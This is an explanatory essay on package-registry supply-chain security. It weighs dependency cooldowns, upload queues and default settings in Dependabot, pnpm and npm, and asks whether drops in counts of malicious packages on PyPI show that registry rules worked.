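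The programmer Cal Paterson objects to cooldowns on moral grounds. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, he argues that people who wait depend on others to get hacked first, and he calls those others "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". On this view, if everyone waited, nobody would be left to raise the alarm. William Woodruff, whose November 2025 essay popularized cooldowns, replied that the alarm really comes from security companies that scan new packages for profit. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) argued that the people who will benefit from a cooldown weren't reviewing updates anyway.

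Woodruff is mostly right about the free-rider problem, since scanners can detect malicious packages before anyone installs them. But LiteLLM's reports came from users, and a cooldown helps only if a person or machine examines the package during the wait. How much it helps depends on the quality of the scanning. Cooldowns also make good AI scanners more useful, because even a scan that takes several hours can finish before the first cautious user installs the package. This weakens the idea that rules and models are rivals.

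Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new version for a few days while scanners examine it and maintainers receive a notice. Debian, a Linux distribution, makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would protect people who never change a setting, and the notice might alert a maintainer to a release they didn't make. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but thought it would be hard to take away instant publication now that developers expect it. One developer complained that a queue would delay their own work whenever a new feature had to pass through three or four of their packages. npm's publish-time scan is in effect a five-minute queue, approximately, which avoids that problem but leaves no time for people to review the release.

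The third objection is that cooldowns may not stop packages that are malicious from the start. OpenSourceMalware warns that they "can be useless" against typosquatting and dependency confusion. A three-day wait would block a misspelled package that researchers catch on its first day. It would not stop the PhantomRaven packages that were still live two months after the campaign began, or the eight npm packages that attackers had been publishing since 2023. Few people watch an obscure package, so it can easily stay live longer than any wait developers would tolerate. Attackers could also make malware stay inactive until a typical cooldown has passed. Scanners that read the code could still find it, but it would cause no damage during the wait that might alert anyone.

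### Why defaults matter so much

Before cooldowns became a default, few projects used them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the cooldown option, 135 of them (9%) had turned it on. None of the 135 later abandoned it completely, which suggests that the wait caused little trouble. Automated checkers prompted many of the adoptions. Of the 75 made for security reasons alone, 43 followed a checker's warning.

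In July GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's ordinary updates. The wait now applies to every project that uses Dependabot and had not set a preference. In the sample, 91% had not chosen this protection themselves. The default delays only the updates Dependabot proposes, so a developer or AI agent who runs an install command can still get a version published a minute ago.

Installers are less consistent. pnpm 11 has waited one day by default since spring 2026, but Santos-Grueiro notes that it still accepts a newer version if no older one fits the request. If users set the same delay themselves, pnpm enforces it without that exception. npm's cooldown is off by default, according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*. Because npm is the standard installer for the largest registry, turning on a one-day wait there by default would probably protect more people than any further improvement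 to the optional rules.

### Whether the rules have reduced attacks

The most quoted before-and-after figures come from ReversingLabs, which detected 1,575 malicious packages on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, a fall of 43%, according to Security Boulevard. Detections also fell by 60% on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET languages. ReversingLabs says the declines coincided with investment in security features such as mandatory two-factor login and trusted publishing.

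These measures don't explain the lower count well. PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, so the rule was in force throughout the year with the higher count. Neither measure stops a stranger from opening an account and publishing a new malicious package, which is how most malicious packages reach PyPI. The person who flooded PyPI with empty projects in 2025 set up two-factor login before starting.

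The 2025 fall in PyPI detections may only mean that attackers moved to other registries. npm detections more than doubled that year, according to ReversingLabs, and that increase was several times larger than PyPI's decrease. OpenSourceMalware found that malware on PyPI then grew steadily from January to May 2026, and faster than on npm relative to its starting level. A few more or fewer campaigns could explain changes of this size. The rules may have contributed to the 2025 fall, but these figures can't establish that, and they count packages rather than victims.

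The changes of mid-2026 will be just as hard to judge from totals. *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) reports that Australian police arrested the people behind TeamPCP in late August, about a day before the attack on that package. If npm worms become rarer over the following months, the cause could be the arrests, npm 12 or Dependabot's new default.

Comparing users during the same attack would avoid most of this difficulty. Registries can often tell which installer and version requested a file. After the next takeover on npm, GitHub could report how many downloads of the malicious version came from npm 12 and how many from older versions, and investigators could compare infections between the two groups. Researchers could do the same with projects that kept Dependabot's three-day wait and projects that set it to zero. For PyPI, the LiteLLM report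 provides a baseline of 40 to 50% of installs taking the latest version. If that share falls to 20% during the next comparable attack, cooldowns and lock files will have roughly halved the number of people exposed each hour.
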